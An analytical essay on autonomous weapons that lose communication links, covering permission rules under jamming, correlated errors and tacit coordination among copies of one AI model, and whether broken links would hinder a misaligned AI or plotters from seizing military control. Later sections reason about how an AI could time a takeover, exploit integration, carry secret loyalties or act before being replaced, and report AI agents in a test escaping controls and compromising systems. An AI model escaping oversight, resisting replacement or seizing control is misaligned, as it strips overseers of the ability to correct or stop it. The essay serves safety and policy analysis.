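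In Oktenli's example, a loitering munition loses its link and its satellite navigation, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly withdraws the weapon's permission to attack, but restores it in full when one of these conditions briefly improves. If conditions hover around the threshold, the weapon can alternate between attacking and holding fire, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". An enemy could cause this on purpose with short bursts of jamming, which he says can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

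His answer is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A weapon should lose a permission as soon as a necessary condition fails, and regain it only after lasting evidence, independent confirmation, fresh input from an operator or some combination of these. Similarly, a thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 stops it from repeatedly starting and stopping around 20.

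If jamming lets a link work for only 2 seconds in every 10, a rule that restores permission to fire on contact will restore it six times a minute, for 12 seconds in total. An enemy who controls the jamming then also controls when the weapon may fire. A rule that requires 30 continuous seconds of contact would never restore permission under this jamming. The contact has to be continuous, because a rule that added up the separate periods would restore permission in less than two and a half minutes.

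The stricter rule has a price even when nobody is jamming. If a link drops out at random, on average once every $m$ seconds, and each dropout restarts the count, the average wait for $T$ unbroken seconds is:

$$m\left(e^{T/m}-1\right)$$

This leaves out the time when the link is down. For a 30-second rule it gives:

| Average time between dropouts | Average wait for permission |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 39 seconds |
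| 20 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 5 seconds | 34 minutes |

A drone with 20 minutes of fuel would almost always regain permission if the link dropped out every ten seconds, but would have less than a 50% chance if the link dropped out every five. Oktenli therefore doesn't propose one number for all weapons. A short-range defence against many incoming missiles can't wait as long as a munition circling near civilians.

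He wants developers to state what must be true before the weapon may take each kind of action. The conditions could include working sensors, an accurate position and a confirmed target. If any of these changes before the weapon acts, the permission should lapse. Testers should then jam the weapon and plot its permissions over time to see whether any come back too early. The 2023 directive already provides for tests when developers add or change an operating state, so this wouldn't need a new legal framework.

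The same asymmetry could make weapons easier to recall. A recall only takes permissions away, so a weapon could obey it in the first two-second window, while an order to attack would have to wait for lasting contact. The recall would still need authentication, or the enemy could send a fake one.

### Would jamming create a sanctuary?

Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously and be safe from attack. He replies that leaving a weapon with full permission doesn't defeat the jamming, and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would have each weapon keep a minimum set of abilities under jamming, which might include navigating, tracking a target, relaying data or returning home. It might even attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, but other kinds would need outside confirmation.

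This reduces the sanctuary but doesn't remove it. If the weapon needs outside confirmation to attack a truck, the truck is safe from it for as long as the jamming lasts. Other weapons may still reach the truck, and the jammer reveals its position by transmitting, so a commander could choose the jammer as a target before launch. If the army instead lets the weapon attack trucks using only its own sensors, the sanctuary shrinks, but the machine is choosing the target again. Oktenli's scheme helps by letting lawyers and testers examine the choice between these two rules before anyone uses the weapon, but it doesn't settle which rule they should choose.

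Software can easily measure a broken link, but it also has to notice when its evidence is bad, which is harder. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) said that people or machines should be able to tell whether an autonomous system is working within its "envelope of competence". AI can fail this test because its performance may drop sharply outside the conditions of its training, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that such failures can be hard to detect. If a vision model classifies a school bus as a missile launcher with high confidence, thirty seconds of steady evidence will only confirm the mistake. Using several sensors helps only if the same disguise or training gap doesn't fool them all.

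Oktenli's article gives no test results. He has built a testbed with physical sensors for related ideas. Its description, *Research Platform*, mentions associated patent disclosures, so he may have a financial interest in the approach. In June, he argued in another article for the Modern War Institute that limits on autonomous weapons would speed up their use, because commanders won't field a system whose behavior they can't limit. That is plausible in peacetime, but if the limits kept stopping drones from attacking during a war, commanders might well ask to change the 30 seconds to five.

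### Writing a commander's intent into a machine

Some military writers want to go further and give weapons a version of the commander's intent that guides human units when they are cut off. Modern War Institute published one such argument in 2025. According to Oktenli's summary, later proposals published there would give the machine boundaries, constraints on what it may recognise as a target, rules for aborting, and conditions for continuing, rerouting, waiting or attacking.

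The company that had to destroy a mortar team without crossing a river shows what happens to an order in this form. For a drone, the order might become:

- Target: mortars
- Area: Hills 101 and 102, near bank only
- Time: until noon
- Abort: if anyone unarmed is within 50 metres

The drone can follow the mortars to Hill 102, because somebody drew the area large enough to include it, and it will stay off the far bank. If the crew surrenders, the drone still detects a mortar with people beside it, and it may attack them unless its vision model can tell that they have put down their weapons. If the army has stopped using the supply road that the mortars were shelling, the attack no longer serves a purpose, but none of the four lines mentions the road.

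Such orders state the limits of a task but not its purpose. They resemble the detailed instructions that mission command was supposed to replace.

Developers could instead train a system to pursue the purpose itself, but they would need a way to measure success. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon whose task is to reduce the enemy's presence, which it measures by the sound of gunfire. It starts attacking construction sites and fireworks because silencing them also improves its score. In another scenario, a surveillance drone meant to track enemy movements starts tracking aid convoys. Both cases are invented and apply mainly to systems that learn a goal. Most of today's drones use vision models that recognize a fixed list of objects, and for them misidentification is the more immediate danger.

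Colijn and Podar also imagine a weapon that ignores a recall because the order conflicts with its instruction to "defend at all costs". Even a weapon with much simpler software would fail to obey a recall if it lost its link, because the order would never arrive. The essay Oktenli discusses, from the US Army journal *Military Review*, proposes that commanders supervise weapons continuously and withdraw a weapon's authority when it becomes unreliable. Jamming can prevent that too, so the weapon itself would have to store the conditions under which it loses its authority.

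Someone has to think of those conditions in advance. Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a computer warning of an American missile attack, and credits him with averting nuclear war because he considered information that the computer didn't use. Petrov doubted the 1983 warning partly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to be much larger. A programmer could easily have written that into a rule, but would have had to think of it before the false alarm.

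## Identical AI models on disconnected platforms

If a programmer forgets to write a condition for stopping an attack, every drone that runs the program will lack that condition. Jamming can stop the drones from exchanging messages, but they still run the same software. Platforms that tend to act or fail alike because they share software are correlated.

Suppose 1,000 drones carry copies of one AI model and all lose contact with their operators at once. They could still act alike because they make the same errors, have the same dispositions, or predict what the others will do.

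| Relation | What the drones might do | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Mistake fire engines for missile launchers | Show copies the same images and compare their mistakes |
| Shared dispositions | Tend to attack when their orders are unclear | Put copies in many different situations and look for the same tendency |
| Coordination by prediction | Fly to the same bridge because each expects the others to go there | Keep the task the same, change whether matching pays, and see whether the choices change |

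Testing for shared errors requires known correct answers, which often don't exist for dispositions. For example, people can disagree about whether a drone with unclear orders should attack. A single test also can't show whether the drone's choice reflects a lasting tendency or a reaction to the wording of one order. Coordination is the easiest of these to claim wrongly, because two drones that arrive at the same bridge may both have gone there by default, without predicting each other's choice.

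### A 1% fault in a thousand platforms

Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any mission. If the faults are independent, as with loose cables, about 10 drones fail per mission. The number varies between missions with a standard deviation of about 3, so it usually falls between 4 and 16.

If a flaw in the shared model causes all the faults, no drones fail on 99 missions out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other one. The average is still 10 failures per mission.

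A mixture of shared and independent failures is more realistic. If a tenth of each drone's 1% risk comes from the shared flaw, there is a 0.1% chance that all the drones fail together, and otherwise each has about a 0.9% chance of failing independently.

| Cause of the faults | Average failures | Standard deviation | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 3 | Practically zero |
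| One tenth shared | 10 | 31 | 0.1% |
| Fully shared | 10 | 99 | 1% |

The general formula for the standard deviation is:

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

Here $N$ is the number of platforms, $p$ is each one's chance of failure, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two. In the mixed case $\rho$ is only about 0.1, but the formula multiplies it by 999, the number of other platforms. Buying more drones doesn't average out this risk. With 10,000 drones, the number of faults would vary by about 10% of its average if faults were independent, but still by about three times its average in the mixed case.

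A shared flaw is also hard to find in advance. After 50 missions, independent faults would have produced about 500 failures for engineers to study. With a fully shared flaw, there is a 60% chance that no drone would have failed, so a perfect record would be only weak evidence that the drones have no such flaw.

These figures assume that the flaw appears by chance, but an enemy would look for it. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, warned that if attackers can seize control of one drone, they may be able to seize every drone that shares its code. He also described a model turtle whose markings made computer vision systems classify it as a rifle. An enemy who captured one drone could test disguises against it until one worked, then use that disguise against all the others.

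### Why separate development doesn't guarantee separate mistakes

Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared faults by having several teams write the same program separately. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two US universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.

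Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs were reliable, failing on about 0.07% of the inputs on average, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so separate teams can make mistakes in the same places.

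Buyers may also choose less diversity than would be good for them as a group. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, shows how this can happen with a mathematical model of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Two firms hire from the same pool, and each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate, evaluators. Each firm can be better off choosing the algorithm, yet together they can make worse hires than if both had used their own evaluators, because a shared ranking repeats the same misjudgements instead of assessing the candidates afresh.

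The result concerns hiring, but an army has a similar problem if it wants two models to confirm each target. Suppose the best available model makes a particular mistake 1% of the time. Running it twice on the same image still gives a 1% error rate. Two weaker models that each make the mistake 3% of the time would both make it only 0.09% of the time if their errors were independent.

### How alike language models' errors are

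Today's language models make the same errors far more often than chance would predict, even when different companies made the models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

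More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs. Some of this similarity may come from the test questions. If an answer key contains a mistake, for example, two models that answer correctly will seem to make the same error. But the pattern suggests that an army would gain less diversity than it hopes by buying the best models from several companies.

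Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so model error doesn't explain the whole gap.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while citing 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If individual errors are equally large, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 27% to 37% for three people. The comparison is approximate because the human range comes from earlier research and some events surprise everyone.

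None of these studies tested the small vision models that most target-recognising drones carry. But they compared different models, and copies of one model should have even more in common. If the software has no randomness, copies given the same image will make practically the same mistake every time.

### Dispositions in simulated wars

The best-known evidence on how AI models tend to act in military settings comes from simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers. The models could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model determined the consequences. All five tended to escalate at first, although peaceful actions were more common than escalation and nuclear use was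 rare. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar risks.

This suggests that models from different companies can share a disposition. But the simulated crises may have encouraged escalation, and a model that escalates when playing a president may not do so when it controls a drone. To find out, testers would have to put the model in the drone's role and vary the orders, terrain and wording.

A shared disposition also doesn't make every copy act at once. If each of 1,000 drones has a 5% chance of attacking when its orders are unclear, and the drones act independently, about 50 will attack. But if every drone carries the same badly worded order, and that order raises the chance to 90%, about 900 will attack.

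### Can copies coordinate without messages?

People can sometimes coordinate without communicating by choosing an option that stands out. Two friends who lose each other in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower. Copies of an AI model could be better at this, because each could in principle predict the others by examining its own reasoning.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates this kind of prediction from habit. The researchers asked 301 people and 16 language models to name a city, a colour, a number and nine other things. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner's answer or differ from it. The researchers ran each model 50 times per question, with no shared memory, and measured how often two answers agreed.

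| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Most of the agreement between copies was habit, since they agreed 58% of the time even when they had no reason to. Agreement rose to 72% when matching was rewarded, which shows that the models also took the partner into account. For example, only 6% of answers were the number 1 when any number would do, but 79% were when matching was rewarded.

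If drones behaved like this and 1,000 of them tried to meet without communicating, on average at least 720 would go to the same place. If they instead tried to spread out over different targets, at least 270 would still go to the same one. Copies that try to differ can fail because each uses the same reasoning and arrives at the same "unusual" choice.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told all 13 models they tested, so their results can't show whether it helped. The models played one-round games without communicating. The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 was the worst Nash equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, and 1 was the best possible joint result. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

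In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven game types, and GPT-5.6 Luna also did well. The other 11 models, all smaller and open-weight, varied widely, and several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. In games with four to six players and three possible actions, most of the smaller models did worse than the equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two stronger models out of the larger games because of cost, so it is unclear how well they would coordinate in a group, let alone among 1,000 drones.

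Small changes can also upset coordination between copies. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner can see the animal. Removing the wall is the best choice because the players haven't agreed what the light means.

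GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5%. It turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Gemini 3 Pro developed a consistent code and could coordinate with itself. But renaming the light signals or translating the instructions into German changed how several models played, and newer models didn't consistently do better.

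Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that models matched or beat people on many questions but did worse than people when the obvious answer depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated better, but more reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list. Two copies that do this will agree only if their lists start with the same option, and two drones may well list the targets they detect in different orders.

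Copies also have trouble recognising each other's work. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked to identify which model had written a text did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. This matters less if developers tell each drone that the others carry the same model. Developers can also give the drones shared conventions before launch. Hayler and colleagues found that giving players the same short written principles improved coordination in a range of games.

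### What prediction cannot supply

A drone can't work out a fact that only another drone has seen, however similar their models are. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents different halves of a calculation, so that each needed the other's number to get the final answer. With a shared store of notes, both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. When each agent had a private store instead, they never succeeded.

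The same limit applies to a cut-off drone that finds a gap in the enemy's air defences. Its copies might all react the same way if they found the gap, but the drone can't transmit its discovery to them.

The experiment also shows why researchers must rule out hidden communication before concluding that agents coordinated by predicting one another. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

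### Teamwork learned before launch

Developers can train drones as a team in advance, so that the drones don't have to work out a common plan after they lose contact. This method is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

Suppose two drones have to attack two radars, one to the north and one to the south. In a simulator, the training software has access to both drones' sensor data and actions. It gives them a high score if they hit both radars and a low one if they attack the same radar. Over many simulated missions, the software adjusts the drones' models until drone 1 usually attacks the northern radar and drone 2 the southern one. The developers then remove the part of the software that had access to both drones' data. In combat, each drone uses only its own sensors, memory and assigned number, but the two still divide the targets between them.

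The drones can even carry identical models, because each drone has a different number that determines its role. This avoids the trouble that copies had choosing different answers in the experiments.

A well-known version of the method is QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018 and tested on combat in the video game StarCraft II. Each unit $i$ learns a value $Q_i$ for every action it could take, based on what it has observed. During training, another network combines these into $Q_{\text{total}}$, the value of the whole team's actions, under one condition:

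$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{total}}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0$$

This means that raising one unit's value can never lower the team's value. Each unit can therefore choose its own highest-value action without exchanging messages with the others, and together these choices give the highest team value that the network can represent.

This is a more dependable way for a cut-off force to act together than asking language models to guess each other's choices. The coordination comes from training, and developers can measure it in a simulator with every link switched off. Whoever controls the training can therefore also influence how the drones act together later.

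Joint training works best when the mission resembles the simulations. If drone 1 sees that somebody has already destroyed the northern radar, it may turn south while drone 2 also heads there as planned. The drones can learn to handle this if drone 2 can also see the northern radar. Otherwise, both may attack the same target.

Teams can also learn habits that outsiders don't share. Hayler and colleagues explain that developers usually train cooperative agents alongside the partners they will later work with. Agents from separate training runs may have learned incompatible conventions. A left turn might mean "follow me" to one team's drones and "stay away" to another's. A drone from the second team would then be a poor replacement for one lost from the first.

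### How copies drift apart

Drones running identical software can act differently because they receive different inputs after launch. One may encounter smoke where another encounters a clear road. If only 50 of the 1,000 drones encounter a fire engine, a shared tendency to attack fire engines will affect at most those 50.

Memory can widen such differences. If a model keeps notes on its mission and uses them as later inputs, an early mistake in one drone's notes can affect its decisions for hours. Drones that carry only a fixed vision model have fewer opportunities to diverge in this way. Some software also makes random choices. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, copies agreed more often when the models were set to be less random.

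Updates can also leave drones in the same force running different versions of a model. If jamming begins partway through an update, 600 drones may have the new version and 400 the old one. Damage creates further differences. A cracked lens changes what a drone sees, and an overheated computer may make it react too late.

These differences make a failure of all 1,000 drones less likely, but they don't make the drones independent. Two drones with different notes can still both be disposed to attack when their orders are unclear. A cracked lens also doesn't remove a flaw that somebody planted in the model before launch.

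Some triggers reach the whole force despite local differences. A false satellite-navigation signal can affect every drone in a region, and a date-dependent bug can affect every drone at midnight. Losing the link is another such trigger. If wide-area jamming cuts off 1,000 drones at once, they all start their lost-link behaviour at about the same time. A fault in that software would then appear across the force when operators could no longer correct it.

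### Buying different models

Using several AI models can limit how many drones one flaw affects. Suppose an army divides its drones equally among three models, each with a one in 100 chance of a flaw that disables every drone running it during a mission. If the models fail independently, the chance of losing the whole force falls from one in 100 to one in a million. But the chance of losing at least a third of it rises from one in 100 to about three in 100, because any of the three models could fail.

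Whether three designs are better than one depends on how many failures the army can tolerate. If it needs half its drones to defend a city, three designs are much safer. But if failing drones attack civilians, 333 of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and three designs make a catastrophe of at least that size more likely.

The calculation also assumes that the designs have nothing in common. If a tenth of each design's risk comes from a flaw that all three share, the chance of losing the whole force is about one in 1,000, not one in a million. Such a flaw could arise if companies train their models on the same pictures of tanks or build on the same open-source software. Models from three companies may therefore offer less protection than two models that use different training data and different sensors, such as a camera and a radar.

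Using different models has other drawbacks. The army has to test, update and secure three models instead of one, and an intruder has three suppliers to attack, although breaking into one would give access to only part of the force. The second- and third-best models may also make more mistakes. If they misidentify targets much more often than the best one, the army would be accepting more ordinary accidents to reduce the risk of a rare large one.

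Drones running different models may also coordinate less well when they can't communicate. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, different models matched each other's choices less often than copies of the same model did, but were better at choosing different answers. Mixed drones might therefore be worse at meeting in one place and better at spreading out over a search area. An army could get much of the same spread without buying another model by assigning each drone its own area before launch.

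Armies can also stagger their updates. If a new version goes to 100 drones first, a serious flaw may appear before the other 900 receive it. While they wait, those 900 keep any faults the update was meant to fix. Testers could also miss a flaw that appears only when the link fails, unless they jam the first 100 drones during the trial.

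## Whether broken links protect against a central takeover

Integrating military systems reduces the number an intruder has to break into, whereas buying several AI models increases it. In an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, Khursheed and Turner argue that integration lowers the capability a misaligned AI would need to seize control of armed force. If they are right, anything that undid the integration, including enemy jamming, might raise the required capability again.

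Suppose, for illustration, that an army has ten separate systems, and an AI has an independent 50% chance of breaking into each. Its chance of capturing all ten is about one in 1,000. If a single platform controls all ten, the AI only has to break into that platform, so its chance rises to 50%. Even if the army spent more on protecting the platform and cut that chance to 5%, the AI would still be about 50 times more likely to capture all ten than if they were separate.

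Making a takeover harder matters only for some AIs. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that the kind of AI he has in mind could beat the combined forces of the entire world if it were pointed towards that goal. Such an AI might not need an army's network, so splitting the network might not stop it. But Joe Carlsmith suggests in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI has to consider whether an attempt would fail. Broken links could make a difference if an AI, or a small group using one, could take over through a well-connected military but not otherwise.

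Even then, they prevent a takeover only if several things are true:

1. A takeover needs live links to most of the force.
2. In a war, those links will be down.
3. They will be down when somebody attempts the takeover.
4. The parts that are cut off are not already under the same influence.
5. People in those parts can refuse to take part.

The last two can partly substitute for each other, because a crew might refuse to act on a false target displayed by tampered software.

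### How much of the force a takeover needs

Holding a country against a loyal army takes more than a few captured units. In an army of ten brigades, a usurper who controlled one would lose if the other nine fought back, and would have to keep sending that brigade new orders during the fighting. This is the best reason to think that a takeover needs live links to most of the force.

Successful coups, however, often begin with a small part of an army. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which officers try to end up on the winning side. If the plotters can convince everybody that they have already won, most units only have to stay in barracks rather than fight for them.

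An intruder's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how many systems it needs. The AI with a one in 1,000 chance of capturing all ten systems has a 38% chance of capturing at least six and a 95% chance of capturing at least three.

Jamming can also help a plotter by keeping other units in barracks. A battalion that hears nothing and waits for orders is almost as useful to the plotter as one that has agreed not to interfere. But it may not stay passive for long, because its officers will learn what happened when contact returns. They may be less willing to accept rule by an AI than by a general they know. A plotter who relied on their confusion would have to take control quickly or present a human as head of the new government.

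People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that enough disruption by AI can take this away. A government whose army can't receive orders for two days has lost much of its control over the army for those two days, even if nobody else can command it. That loss might be enough for an AI whose only goal was to stop the army from interfering.

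### An enemy decides what to jam

Evidence from Ukraine suggests that long breaks in communication are most likely at the front, while headquarters further back can usually find another route. A usurper would probably care more about the units further back. Suppose an army has four brigades at the front and six spread around the country. If jamming cuts off the four at the front, a usurper at headquarters can still reach the other six, which are closer to the capital. In a war over Taiwan, the heaviest jamming would be thousands of kilometres from Washington.

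An enemy chooses its targets to win the war, not to protect the other side's government from a coup, which it might even welcome. If it learned that a usurper was ordering units home from the front, it could let those orders through.

The links to the rear could still fail if an enemy attacked satellites, cables and headquarters together. In Nissen and Gallup's scenario without satellites, a usurper who had captured the joint headquarters would have lost contact with the commanders directly below. This is the strongest case for the argument that broken links protect against a takeover, although a usurper who had captured the air headquarters would still have reached the Air Force wing. The link would also have to fail completely or almost completely, because short orders can get through jamming that stops video.

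### Choosing the moment

A usurper who can choose when to act will choose a time when the links work. If heavy jamming disrupts an army's network on 5% of days, an attempt on a random day has a 5% chance of running into it, while a planned attempt has almost no chance. A misaligned AI wouldn't need to wait for a war, either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) recounts that OpenAI overhauled its emergency response after AI agents taking part in a test escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

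There are still reasons to expect a takeover attempt during a war. In peacetime, many missiles are in storage and many drones have no warheads, so capturing the network would give an AI less usable force. War also speeds up the approval of autonomous weapons and gives officers a reason to accept strange orders. And an AI might not be able to choose when to act if its developers were about to replace it or had begun to suspect it.

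But the last days before a war are particularly dangerous. Crews load weapons, units move towards their positions and commanders widen the permissions for using force, while the enemy may not yet have started jamming. A usurper would then have most of the advantages of war without the broken links.

The prospect of jamming could even lead an AI to attempt a takeover sooner, since an AI that expects to lose half its links when war starts has less reason to wait. It might deter an AI that is undecided about trying at all, but only if that AI also doubts it could succeed before the war.

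### Influence that arrived before the jamming

Jamming stops a new order from reaching a drone, but it can't remove what somebody has already put into the drone's software. Copies of a model can share a disposition without exchanging messages. Tom Davidson and colleagues warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which would serve a hidden master while appearing to serve everyone. If such systems spread through a military before a coup, some of them could keep serving that master after losing contact.

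Weapons are only one place where this influence could begin. The AI Now Institute's *AI admin tools pose a threat to national security* points out that AI models already help the US military with communications, coding, data processing and IT support requests. Even jobs that look insignificant can give an AI influence. An AI that writes code for a radio or a drone, for example, has influenced a system that will later run without it, and the person who checks the code may have hundreds of other changes to check.

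Pressure to move quickly will make such influence harder to find. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). CNAS considers the urgency appropriate but expects alignment to become more important as the military uses more AI. The strategy's acceptance of imperfect alignment suggests that some models will enter service with faults that more testing might have caught, though it doesn't prove that anyone will field a disloyal model.

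Secret loyalties in military AI are still only a prediction, and they would have to survive testing, updates and differences between versions. Unexpected events would also be a problem, because a cut-off platform can follow a plan but can't learn that the plan has changed. Suppose events have a 10% chance each hour of making the plan useless. The chance that it is still usable is then 53% after six hours and 8% after a day. Broken links would therefore do little to stop a seizure that succeeded within a few hours, but they would make it much harder to run a country's armed forces for a month on instructions given before the war.

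### Crews, and weapons without crews

Crews can refuse an order, though they may be less likely to than we would hope. The argument that broken links protect against a takeover also assumes that weapons will still have human crews. Plotters have always depended on soldiers to carry out a coup, and Davidson and colleagues worry that AI will remove that dependence. Scharre, in his interview with Rodriguez, describes a possible "battlefield singularity", when war moves faster than people can think. A military close to that point would give people few chances to say no.

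Suppose each person in an air force has an independent 30% chance of refusing an order to bomb the capital. If 100 pilots receive the order, about 30 aircraft stay on the ground, and all 100 almost never take off. If one operator controls 100 drones, all of them have a 70% chance of taking off together. The attack averages 70 aircraft in both cases, but a usurper who needs at least 80 has about a 2% chance of getting them with the pilots and a 70% chance with the operator.

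A cut-off crew that refuses to take part also has a limited effect. Its refusal matters if the usurper needs that crew's missiles, but if the usurper has enough elsewhere, the crew avoids taking part without being able to warn anyone.

### When the defenders are cut off too

In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on radio and television and forbade soldiers to obey them. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the putsch collapsed within days. In July 2016, part of Turkey's army tried to seize power. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke by video call to a television presenter, who held her phone up to the camera while he urged people to go out into the streets, and the coup failed overnight.

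Both presidents had other advantages, including loyal generals. But both times, the plotters had failed to cut a link that the government needed. Widespread jamming could have cut it for them. Plotters can finish planning before a coup starts, whereas the people opposing it have to find out what is happening, agree on a response and tell thousands of others.

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Jamming can stop a loyal headquarters from both sensing and intervening. It may hinder a usurper less, because a usurper who doesn't mind mistakes needs little sensing and may have sent the orders before the links failed.

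Defenders would also have to work out who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times at RAND. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. After a week of game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world.

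The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. Wrongly blaming China might have started a war while the AI continued to spread. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as the scenario supposed. They wanted secure communications and backup systems ready beforehand, along with a plan to identify and shut down compromised machines, including robots.

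Exercises like this show what informed people worry about, but not how a real AI would behave. The organisers also chose how far the AI had spread. Still, jamming would make the participants' first problem worse. A unit could have gone silent because an enemy jammed its link, its software failed or an AI disconnected it, and each calls for a different response.

### Cutting the network on purpose

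If broken links hindered a rogue AI, a government might want to cut links itself. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers shutting down the whole internet to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. He assumes an AI that is spreading around the world, can survive without people to maintain it and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe.

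| What to shut down | Why it might help | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The routes that the largest carriers announce to other networks | Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable | Many of the carriers are outside the United States, and automatic safeguards might reverse the change |
| The root servers, which help computers turn website names into numeric addresses | Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States | Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly |
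| Exchange points and undersea cables | Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic | There are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private networks |

Vermeer thinks that shutting down the root servers might be the most practical way to shut down the internet, but that it might not hinder a capable AI much. People need website names because numeric addresses are hard to remember, but an AI could use the numbers directly. He thinks it would be impossible to disconnect every cable and exchange point quickly, because the internet has too many routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate the search.

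Vermeer also examines the more drastic option of exploding nuclear weapons high above the earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack on them. He considers the option unlikely to be viable.

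A military network is a much smaller problem than the internet because it has one owner, who can order a data centre to switch off or separate one part of the network from another. Vermeer leaves such local measures out of his analysis but says they are probably critical to any overall strategy. The owner also has an advantage over an enemy jammer, because military radios need secret keys that the owner issues and regularly replaces. A government could cut off a captured unit without jamming by no longer sending it new keys. But a usurper who had captured the system that issues the keys could do the same to loyal units.

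The features that help a military network survive enemy jamming would also help a rogue AI inside the network stay in contact with its copies while the military tried to cut it off.

Technology companies already face a version of this problem. Axios notes that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull." Companies are therefore testing layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the computing resources they use. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Shutting down AI is easier for a company that owns the servers than for an army whose drones carry their own models. To stop a drone in flight, the shutdown order would have to reach it, or the drone would have to monitor itself.

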